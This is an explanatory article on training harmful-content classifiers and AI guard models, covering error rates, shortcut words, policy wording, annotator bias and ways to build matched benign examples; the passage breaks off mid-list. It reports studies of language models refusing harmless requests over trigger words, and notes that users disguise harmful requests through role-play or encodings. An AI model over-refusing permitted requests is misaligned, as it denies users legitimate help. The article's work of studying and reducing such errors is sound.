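# Balancing harmful and benign examples in training data for harmful-content classifiers

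## Why classifiers flag harmless content

A harmful-content classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether content, usually text, breaks a rule against things like threats, hate speech, fraud or instructions for making weapons. Developers train it on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign. Social media platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on users' requests. A classifier can err by letting harmful content through or by flagging harmless content. Over-flagging means flagging harmless content often enough to burden legitimate users.

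Hate-speech classifiers can flag harmless discussion of chess. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's channel for "harmful and dangerous" content while he was presenting a chess podcast, and restored it within a day. YouTube gave no specific reason, and Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had set off an automatic filter. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, could not establish why YouTube acted, but they ran two hate-speech classifiers over 681,995 comments from five chess channels to see whether such a mistake was plausible. Of 1,000 flagged comments that they checked by hand, 82.4% were harmless, including one that began "White's attack on Black is brutal."

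### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier takes in the item to judge, sometimes with context such as an attached image or the earlier turns of a conversation, and normally gives a score for each kind of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a moderation model built at OpenAI that gives eight scores: one each for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three more for especially severe subcategories. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any item that scores above it. The platform decides separately what to do with a flagged post, and may remove it, put a warning label on it or send it to a human reviewer.

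A classifier on a platform judges finished posts, and any harm lies in the post itself, for example because it threatens someone or spreads a fraud. A guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens requests to an AI model or the model's answers, often has to judge earlier. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) receives a user's request before the AI model does. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the policy category and a confidence score. The surrounding application then answers the request, blocks it or passes it on for closer review. Because there is no answer to inspect yet, the guard must infer from the request alone whether answering would help someone do harm.

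Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the harmfulness of prompts with the safety of the resulting interactions, using about 6,000 prompts and seven open-weight language models. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any of the models. When four of the classifiers they trained saw only the prompt, more than half of the interactions they blocked were safe. When the classifiers also saw the answer, the share fell to roughly 40%. This comparison puts prompt screening at a slight disadvantage, because the training examples included the answers. It also counts a malicious request as safe if the model refuses it, whereas a developer who wants to block such requests before they reach the model would not consider blocking them an error.

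### Measuring the errors

Four quantities describe how a classifier performs in use:

- The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic that the classifier will meet.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through. The share it catches is its recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.

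The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. When harm is rare, a classifier can have a low false positive rate even though most of the items it flags are harmless.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of posts in a random sample from the social network Bluesky were harmful. At that rate, a million posts would include 27,000 harmful ones and 973,000 benign ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. The second column of the table shows the results if it wrongly flags 1% instead.

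| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Harmful posts missed | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Benign posts flagged | 48,650 | 9,730 |
| Precision | 33% | 71% |

At 5%, two flags in three are wrong, although the classifier judges 95% of benign posts correctly. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

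precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The first classifier labels 94.9% of all posts correctly, while a classifier that never flagged anything would label 97.3% correctly.

The formula also explains why a classifier can seem more precise in testing than it is in use. On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, the first classifier would have a precision of 95%. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software firm, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages in about that proportion. Among English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), 95.7% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would yield a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%.

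Some harms are very rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or 400 in a million. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 360 of those, along with about 10,000 harmless prompts. Hate speech was also very rare in a set of chess comments that researchers ran through two classifiers. One classifier flagged just 1.25% of the comments, so its false positive rate can hardly have exceeded about 1%, but 87 of the 100 flags that the researchers checked were wrong.

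The table's second column assumes a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the old one would flag fewer benign posts but also catch fewer harmful ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployed safety classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%, and one classifier tested there had a recall of only 40% at the 1% mark. At those rates, the classifier would correctly flag 10,800 of the million posts, wrongly flag 9,730, and miss 16,200 harmful ones.

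### Who bears the cost

A wrong flag harms the person whose post or request is flagged. In September 2026, TikTok removed a video that warned about a trend of menacing images set outside schools. Illingworth, who made the video, could not find out whether a person had ever watched it (*Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, 2026). Even a quick correction can come too late. Wallace (2026) described in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* how the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta attributed the suspension to unusual account activity, so a content classifier may not have been involved, but a wrongly flagged post can also be restored too late to serve its purpose.

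Average error rates can hide higher rates for particular languages or groups. Meta reports that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) complained that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that one classifier labelled almost 18% of tweets in a corpus aligned with Black users as abusive, compared with 8% in a white-aligned corpus. These rates count all flagged tweets, not only errors, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. Still, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists over-triggering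 on content about marginalised groups among the known faults of safety filters.

When a guard model flags a harmless request, the user loses help, though the loss may be only partial. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would hand flagged requests to a less capable model, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85%.

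When a classifier misses a harmful message, the harm falls on other people, such as the target of a threat or the victim of a fraud, who may never learn of the error. Miss rates also vary with who wrote the message. The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by third parties that someone was being harmed, though Tuzhykov did not test a setting that the service offers for such reports.

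### How a shortcut forms

During training, the classifier scores an example, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the score closer to the label. This process repeats many thousands of times. The procedure does not distinguish features that make a text harmful from features that happen to accompany harm in the training examples. A shortcut is a surface feature that the classifier comes to rely on even though it only accompanies harm in those examples.

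Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign texts, and the word "kill" occurs in 50 of the harmful texts and none of the benign ones. Training then reinforces raising the harm score whenever "kill" appears, because doing so is correct all 50 times. The score also goes up when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, an example of the kind given in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). The developer may well miss this error, because a test set collected in the same way will also contain "kill" only in harmful texts, where raising the score is correct.

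A classifier can learn to associate a phrase with harm even when some of the training examples containing it are harmless. An OpenAI model scored the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful. Markov and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples with that phrase were harmful. Earlier versions also marked "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and testers found that "I hate black cats!" scored high for hate. The "#" sign also raised the score, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets.

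Newer models can take far more account of context, but the problem persists. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a recent guard model, lists harmless prompts flagged because of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured a similar dependence on single words in language models' own refusals, without a separate classifier. They took 20 harmless requests that a small model almost never refused and appended single words to which the model was especially sensitive, mostly sexual or violent terms. Refusals were 37 percentage points higher than when they appended neutral words. They also took harmless requests that models did refuse and replaced one word with a synonym free of harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models.

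### Two kinds of false positive

Some wrongly flagged items are boundary cases, which are benign but share their topic or wording with harmful items. For example, a chemistry teacher might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, or a bank might repeat a scammer's phrases in a warning to customers. Others are ordinary benign content that isn't close to any particular harm but that the classifier treats as unusual, perhaps because of its formatting or rough tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* draws this distinction and reports an example of the ordinary kind. An early version of the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty because only the harmful training examples had been translated.

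A classifier can do well on one kind of harmless message and badly on another. The service in Tuzhykov's study flagged none of 99 unrelated everyday messages, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, and 5.8% of harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by a few edits. A test of only everyday messages would have shown no over-flagging.

Ordinary content can produce more wrong flags than boundary cases because there is far more of it, even though boundary cases are harder to classify. Suppose that 1% of the 973,000 benign posts in the earlier example are boundary cases and that the classifier flags 30% of them. That gives about 2,900 wrong flags. If the classifier also flags 0.5% of the remaining posts, it adds about 4,800 more. A developer who looks only at boundary cases could therefore miss most of the people affected.

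To correct errors on boundary cases, the training set needs benign examples that use the same words as the harmful ones, so that those words no longer predict the label. To correct errors on ordinary content, it needs a broad sample of everyday traffic, including slang, broken formatting and different languages. The HaloGuard dataset keeps a separate pool of examples for each purpose.

Whether a classifier flags harmless content depends on which benign examples are in its training set, as well as how many. Suppose a training set has 50 texts that contain the word "kill", all of them harmful. Adding 10,000 benign texts about recipes and football, none with the word "kill", makes benign content more common overall, so the classifier will probably flag less of everything, including harmful texts. But every training text that contains "kill" is still harmful, so the word remains a perfect predictor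 of harm. Adding just 50 benign texts that contain "kill" reduces the harmful share of texts with that word to half, and the classifier then has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

*GLiGuard* attributes a notable part of its apparent false positives to debatable benchmark labels, on prompts marked safe that a reasonable reviewer might have flagged. A guard's developers have an interest in that explanation, but doubtful labels can also cause problems in training. When people cannot agree whether a training example breaks the rule, its label may teach the classifier the wrong boundary, and adding more examples with equally doubtful labels would only reinforce it.

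## Writing the rule and labelling the examples

Many doubtful labels come from a rule that names a topic without saying which content within it is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a "Violent" category that covers instructions and advice for committing violence, but also "depictions of violence". Read literally, that includes war novels and most war reporting. Annotators who think novels should pass have to invent their own exceptions, which may differ. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions produced inconsistent labels.

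Developers need to write the rule before they collect data because the rule determines which examples they need. If the rule allows people to quote a slur in order to condemn it, the dataset needs such quotations with a benign label. A developer who settles this only after labelling 100,000 posts has to find the quotations again and relabel them. The data depends even more closely on the rule when a language model writes the examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* divided its written policy into 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories, and generated data for each subcategory. Seventeen of the 46 parts describe harmless content. Earlier open guard models had about 9 to 14 broad categories, too few to show whether the data covered, say, both attacking a computer network and defending one.

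### What a usable policy contains

A usable policy describes the prohibited act, the permitted uses closest to it, and examples of both. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* bans, among other things, comparing people to animals because of a protected attribute such as religion or nationality. It allows a documentary about a hate group if the documentary does not support the group. It also allows a film about the history of theories that ranked human groups, but not one claiming that science today proves a group inferior. YouTube's separate guidance on exceptions compares similar cases. For example, footage of surgery is more likely to stay up if the video explains the operation than if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer. Comparing cases on the same topic shows annotators which feature decides the label.

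The definition of the act must also be precise enough for two people to apply it the same way. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that labels content under whatever policy the operator supplies. Its developers contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. A model can do well under the first policy by relying on general ideas of what people find offensive, without using the policy itself. The developers therefore required rater agreement of at least 0.9 on the labels each policy produced.

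Making a policy more precise makes it longer. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Most of Meta's words are enforcement details. In the researchers' tests, this part of a policy helped models the most, reducing unnecessary flags. But annotators and models may still apply different parts of a long policy. When the researchers asked two models to justify their decisions, each cited only about half of Bluesky's 177 rules. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second tended to cite the exceptions.

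### How platforms word their exceptions

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, YouTube's rule and Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* all allow some content that would otherwise look like a violation, but their conditions differ considerably.

| Use | Meta | YouTube | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Allowed if the speaker's intention is clear | May stay up if the video itself contains the condemnation | Welcomes anti-violence advocacy that does not glorify harm |
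| News reporting | Allowed if the intention is clear | May stay up with documentary context or if it is in the public interest | Welcomes factual reporting with suitable labels and framing |
| Education | No separate exception in this policy | May stay up with educational or scientific context | Welcomes research and teaching with suitable labels and framing |
| Art and satire | Allows satire that mocks or criticises the violating element | May stay up with artistic context or as satire of hate speech | Allows fictional violence and clearly labelled parody accounts |

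Meta's exception for condemnation and reporting depends on what the speaker meant, which an annotator has to infer. The policy says "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content," so two annotators could give an unclear quotation opposite labels and both be following the policy. A developer training a classifier on this rule has to replace "may" with a default label. Labelling unclear quotations as harmful would silence some people who quote a slur to condemn it, while labelling them as benign would protect some people who use the quotation as cover.

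For hate speech, YouTube requires context that an annotator can point to in the images or audio. A title or description is not enough, so a clip of hate speech that is condemned only in the description breaks the rule. A classifier that reads titles and descriptions but not the video will find condemnation in an item labelled harmful, and may wrongly learn to treat condemnation as a sign of harm.

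YouTube's reviewers first check for a violation and then decide whether the context is sufficient for an exception. Annotators could record those two answers separately, so that a developer could later retrieve every item that contains a violation but qualifies for an exception. Those items are boundary cases, and a single harmful-or-benign label would not distinguish them from plainly benign items such as cooking videos. YouTube also limits the exceptions. Saying only "Don't try this at home" may not be enough, and some content, such as instructions for self-harm or for a bomb meant to injure people, may get no exception in any context.

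Bluesky's guidelines list expression that the platform welcomes, provided that users label and frame it appropriately. Bluesky explained in *Building Healthier Social Media* that it added this section in 2025 to reduce uncertainty about enforcement. The guidelines do not specify what label or framing a news report needs, so annotators would still need examples.

Labels can also go out of date when a platform changes its rule. In December 2025 YouTube extended its exceptions to public-interest material such as parliamentary proceedings (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). An earlier version of Meta's policy banned expressions such as "I hate" and "I despise" when aimed at a protected group. The current policy no longer lists them, though its introduction still bars "expressions of contempt". If developers store the policy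 version with each label, they can at least find the examples that a change affects.

### Two labels or three

The simplest scheme has two labels, harmful and benign. It matches the final decision a filter has to make, but it puts an article on suicide prevention in the same class as a cooking recipe. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separated the two by labelling web pages safe, topical or toxic. They wanted to filter the pages before language models train on them. A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally or critically, as a history of riots does, while a toxic page promotes the harm or helps people commit it. Topical pages made up 3.4–10.6% of the web collections they examined, and toxic pages 2.1–4.1%. A filter that removed both would probably delete more legitimate pages than harmful ones.

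The topical label marks the boundary cases but doesn't make them easier to classify. GPT-4o applied the scheme with 87% precision and 79% recall on toxic pages overall, but only 73% and 61% on hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attributed the difference to pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident. They also trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false positives were again reporting pages.

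Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", instead covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. To find such content, the Qwen team split its training data in half. On each half it trained a strict model and a permissive one by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and ran both on the other half. It labelled an item controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can treat these items as unsafe or as safe without retraining the guard.

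The table shows how this flexibility affected F1 scores on two benchmarks of user prompts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.

| Benchmark | Two labels only | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

Aegis follows a stricter policy than OpenAI's benchmark, so neither setting suits both. With the wrong setting, the three-label model does worse than the two-label one. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever setting scored better on each benchmark, but an operator would have to choose a setting without knowing the correct labels. The gains were smaller for AI answers than for prompts. The Qwen team suspects that benchmark designers disagree more about prompts, because some allow borderline requests, expecting the AI to answer safely, and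 others block the requests themselves.

A middle label postpones the decision about a disputed item, which is useful if the operator can send it elsewhere, such as to a human reviewer. If the only choices are to publish or remove, someone still has to decide between them. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", came from disagreement between two models. Two models may disagree because people dispute the content, or simply because the models saw few examples like it. A harmless post could therefore be labelled "controversial" because it is in an unfamiliar dialect.

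### One post under two policies

Annotators could label the post "Being gay is a mental illness, and gay people deserve our sympathy" differently depending on which platform's policy they follow. Meta bans insults that allege mental illness on the basis of a protected characteristic, but makes an exception for allegations based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. An annotator following its policy would label the post benign. YouTube bans claims that people are mentally deficient or diseased because of a protected attribute, including sexual orientation. It does not list sympathy as an acceptable context, so an annotator following its policy would label the post harmful. Bluesky's policy bans attacks based on sexual orientation but does not mention illness, so annotators following it might well disagree about whether a sympathetic sentence is an attack.

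Suppose a classifier trained on YouTube's rule flags 90 of 100 such posts. By YouTube's labels, it caught 90 and missed 10, but by Meta's, all 90 flags are false positives. Adding benign examples cannot fix this until the operator decides which rule to enforce. The guard model WildGuard shows a similar pattern on real benchmarks, with an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on OpenAI's benchmark, where the Qwen team judged it too restrictive. Some over-flagging in published comparisons therefore comes from a mismatch between the rule the guard was trained on and the rule used to label the test.

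### How annotators apply the rule

Even a precise rule may be impossible to apply without context. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". It may be part of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, or an attempt to keep a present a surprise if it comes from an older sibling. Annotators who see only the message have to guess. They can label both cases correctly if they see the whole conversation, but a classifier that receives only the message will then get identical inputs with opposite labels, and can do no better than predict the more common label. The annotators and the classifier should therefore receive the same context. Majumdar and colleagues showed their annotators the full post, including any images.

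When harm is rare, percentage agreement is as misleading as overall accuracy: two annotators who each flagged a random 2.7% of posts would still agree on about 95% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement expected by chance *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked annotators whether tweets could offend anyone and whether the tweets offended them personally. Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on the first question, a kappa of 0.48, and 74% of the time on the second, a kappa of 0.30. The two annotators in Majumdar and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.813, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements. Mendu and colleagues'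 two experts scored 0.77 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and discussed the pages they disagreed on to improve the guidelines.

The right way to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined disagreements among language models that labelled AI conversations, and distinguished three causes:

- Operational failure, in which the annotator does the task wrongly, for instance by judging the user's question when the task is to judge the answer. The remedy is to relabel the item.
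- Policy ambiguity, in which the rule doesn't cover the case, such as an answer that declines to give dangerous information but explains how to search for it. The remedy is to amend the rule.
- Value pluralism, in which annotators understand both the item and the rule but hold different values, for example about sexual information. Clearer wording may not bring them together.

At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues regularly discussed ambiguous items and cases where annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. For each category, they audited ten items that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false harmful labels, and ten that the model scored above 50%, to find harm that annotators had missed. They chose items this way because a random sample would consist almost entirely of easy benign items.

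They also looked for wrong labels by training separate models on two halves of the data and having each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the items whose scores conflicted with their labels. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the conflicting items. This resembles the Qwen team's search for controversial content. A conflict can come from a labelling mistake or a real dispute, and somebody has to read the item to find out which.

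### When annotators misread a dialect

An annotator can apply the rule conscientiously and still mislabel an example because they don't know how a community speaks. Sap, Card and colleagues took two widely used sets of tweets, estimated with software which tweets were in African American English, and trained a classifier on each set. The first classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. It also missed 7.9% of the harmful white-aligned tweets, against 1.1% of the harmful African American English ones. The second classifier wrongly marked tweets as abusive at a rate of 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. These error rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so they leave out any harmless tweet that the annotators mislabelled.

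The researchers tested the labels by giving 1,351 tweets to new annotators. Annotators who received no extra information said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgments. The share fell to 33.1% when annotators learned the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that many labels depended on what the annotator knew about the author. It cannot establish which judgments were right, and some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

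Later work found that annotators' attitudes also affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, and tended to rate African American English as more toxic. The link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts was weaker, but still present, in a larger set of 571 posts. Black and white annotators differed much less, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 for the anti-Black posts, so recruiting annotators by race alone would not remove the problem. These results suggest that the same annotators may label too many posts in African American English as harmful and miss attacks on its speakers.

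Members of a community can also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. It argues that dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders is too crude, because insiders disagree about who may use such words and when.

Replacing human annotators with language models does not avoid the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote each of 20 messages in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, and gave them to 19 models. Eighteen rated the African American Vernacular English versions as more toxic on average, and the mean rate of "toxic" answers was about 9 percentage points higher for those versions. The messages were few and artificial, but the pattern held across models from nine organisations, so switching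 supplier may not help. Comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human labels is unlikely to expose the bias, especially if the human annotators share it. A developer can test for it by having annotators or models label the same message in two dialects.

### One standard or several

Researchers disagree about whether a dataset should give each item one correct label. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls the two positions prescriptive annotation, which assumes that one answer is correct, and descriptive annotation, which allows several valid readings of the same text.

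The case for one standard is that a platform enforces one rule, and its users have an interest in getting the same decision for the same post. Disagreement then means an annotator made a mistake or the rule needs work. *CoPE* took this approach but still allowed for different values by training its model on the same content under contradictory policies, with a different label under each, so the model had to read the policy to get the answer right. To build such data, *CoPE* compared two sets of labels and limited manual review to the items on which they differed. This saves work but misses errors common to both sets, which could include misreadings of a dialect.

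Supporters of descriptive annotation argue that much disagreement between annotators is not error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work on a different language task in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. If two of six annotators call a post harmful, a majority vote records it as benign and discards the minority view. A soft label instead records the share who called it harmful, 0.33, and developers can train the classifier to predict that share and test how close it comes. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* cites evidence that models sometimes perform better when trained on soft labels than on a single verdict.

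With soft labels, someone still has to decide which posts to flag. A post with a label of 0.33 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and gets flagged at 0.3, so whoever sets the threshold makes the decision instead of the annotators. Soft labels also preserve mistakes. If four of six annotators misread a dialect and mark a benign post as harmful, the label becomes 0.67, as if they had a real difference of opinion with the other two. A majority vote does worse in that case, because it labels the post harmful with no sign of disagreement.

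A single standard is the better default for a classifier that enforces a platform's own policy, because the outcome is usually yes or no and the user can challenge it against a written rule. The developer should still keep the individual votes, which take little space to store. Without them, nobody can later tell an item on which all six annotators agreed from one on which they split four to two.

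## Making benign examples that resemble harmful ones

A platform's written rules can define which quotations, jokes and technical questions it allows, but a classifier learns these exceptions only if its training set contains enough of them. Ordinary traffic includes many plainly benign requests, such as those for recipes, but very few that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how investigators recognise arson, so developers have to find or write these boundary cases. Many try to build matched pairs, in which a harmful and a benign example share topic and vocabulary but differ in what makes one of them harmful.

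### Collecting real messages or writing new ones

Real messages have the most natural wording, but someone has to find and label them. Because hate speech is rare, researchers often search for it by keyword. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) warns that such searches can substantially bias what a dataset covers. For example, a search for slurs finds harmless posts that quote them but misses harmless posts that resemble hate speech without containing a slur.

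Developers need fewer annotators if an existing classifier assigns the labels, but the labels will include that classifier's mistakes. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a guard model trained on 86,759 examples. These included 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts taken from real conversations and labelled with OpenAI's moderation service. Any harmless prompt that the service wrongly flagged would have entered the training data as harmful.

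Vidgen and colleagues had people write new messages instead. They began with a hate-speech classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. Annotators tried to write messages that the classifier would get wrong, and saw its prediction for each one immediately. The researchers then trained a new classifier with the added messages and repeated the process. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries. Accuracy on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech classifiers, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the last.

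Human labor accounted for most of the cost. In the second round, three to five other annotators checked each original message that had fooled the classifier. Some writers repeatedly entered the same sentence with a different group's name, and others wrote things that nobody would plausibly post. The researchers banned the repeated templates and, from the third round, had annotators take inspiration from real hateful posts.

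In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) advised against looking at a model's predictions while writing examples, because the examples then reflect that one model's weaknesses. The advice suits a test set meant for many models, but a developer fixing one classifier has good reason to target its weaknesses, as long as the training set also contains other examples.

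### Editing an example until its label flips

An editor can also start from an existing example and change just enough to reverse its label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The workers left words such as "horror" and "romantic" alone, so each word appeared under both labels.

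A simple classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly judged 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. Adding the edited reviews to its training data raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. The language model BERT, when trained only on original reviews, lost less accuracy on edited ones. When Kaushik and colleagues kept the number of training examples equal, BERT scored 88.5% on original reviews with the mixed data and 90.2% with original reviews alone. On Amazon product reviews, which were new to it, BERT scored 85.1% with the mixed data and 80.0% with original reviews alone. Using mixed data to break the shortcut therefore lowered accuracy slightly on familiar material and raised it more on unfamiliar material.

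Workers took about five minutes to revise each review and earned $0.65 per revision. The whole study, which also covered a second language task, cost $10,778. For most of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, researchers who knew the data well took one to three minutes per example, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand.

Edited text can carry traces of the editing. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a developer only edits harmful posts into benign ones, those traces appear under one label, and the classifier may learn to use them as a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by editing in both directions. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits also tend to be simplistic. They generated looser rewrites, and in some settings classifiers of positive and negative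 opinion performed better when trained on these than on hand-made edits.

The choice of words to edit matters more for hate speech than for film reviews. From the second round on, half of the entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset were edits. Annotators negated an attack, replaced hostility with praise, or quoted the attack to comment on it, all of which can keep the targeted group's name in the benign version. But they also changed the target, for instance from "black people" to "the local council", which leaves the group's name only in the hateful version.

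Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that edits can increase over-flagging. They trained classifiers with and without edited examples and tested them on posts that mention women or other groups. Adding edited examples raised the false positive rate of a BERT sexism classifier from 16% to 37% and lowered its miss rate from 64% to 33%. This may be partly because the classifier flags more posts of every kind, which a higher threshold could offset. But edits to identity words tended to produce the most false positives. If an editor makes a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with "cyclists", the word "women" is the only difference between the two versions, so the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of sexism.

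In one of Sen and colleagues' tests, the edits reduced the share of harmless HateCheck cases that a BERT hate-speech classifier wrongly flagged from 24% to 8%, and its miss rate also fell. They noted that most edits in the hate-speech data changed emotional words, which may explain why the classifier learned to accept "I absolutely adore Muslims." For hate speech, mixing several types of edit also reduced false positives without lowering the F1 score. Editors should therefore usually keep the group's name and change what the post says about it.

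### Generating pairs from a written policy

A language model can write both the harmful and the benign example in a pair from a policy. Most of the work is then writing the policy and checking the output. *WildGuard* used GPT-4 to write harmless prompts about sensitive topics, as well as prompts that only look unsafe, for instance because a word has two meanings. *HaloGuard 1.0* was more systematic and gave every narrow kind of harm in its policy a benign counterpart. Generated prompts are often too tidy and too alike, so a classifier may learn the generator's style instead of the policy.

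*HaloGuard 1.0* includes part of its policy on violence, with an entry on choosing and using accelerants (substances that help a fire spread) for arson. The entry lists cue words that harmful and legitimate requests share: "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the benign uses most easily confused with the harm: analysing fire investigation reports, detecting accelerants in forensic science, lighting campfires and teaching fire science. A harmful prompt built from this entry might ask for help choosing an accelerant to burn down a building, while its benign counterpart might ask how investigators use a pour pattern to distinguish arson from an accident.

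The pipeline gives each benign counterpart one of nine legitimate angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. For a harmful example about arson, the counterpart could be a legal question about how courts treat evidence of an accelerant, or an etymological one about where the word "arson" comes from. The instructions for each counterpart name four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, and forbid operational detail. A search-backed check corrected errors in about 3% of these references.

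To make the prompts sound less generated, the pipeline retrieves a prompt on a related topic, from real users or a benchmark, and has the model imitate its length, tone and vocabulary. The model writes the harmful prompt and its benign counterpart in a single step from the same sample, so if the sample is a terse fragment, both prompts should be too. The developers also compensated for the model's tendency to write longer texts than requested.

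Users sometimes disguise harmful requests as role-play, claim authority, or use an unusual format. HaloGuard's pipeline adds more than 60 such framings, along with code blocks, encodings and altered spelling. It applies the same framings and alterations to the harmful and benign examples in a pair, so that they do not predict the label.

Automated checks then look for several kinds of error:

- The label does not fit the content.
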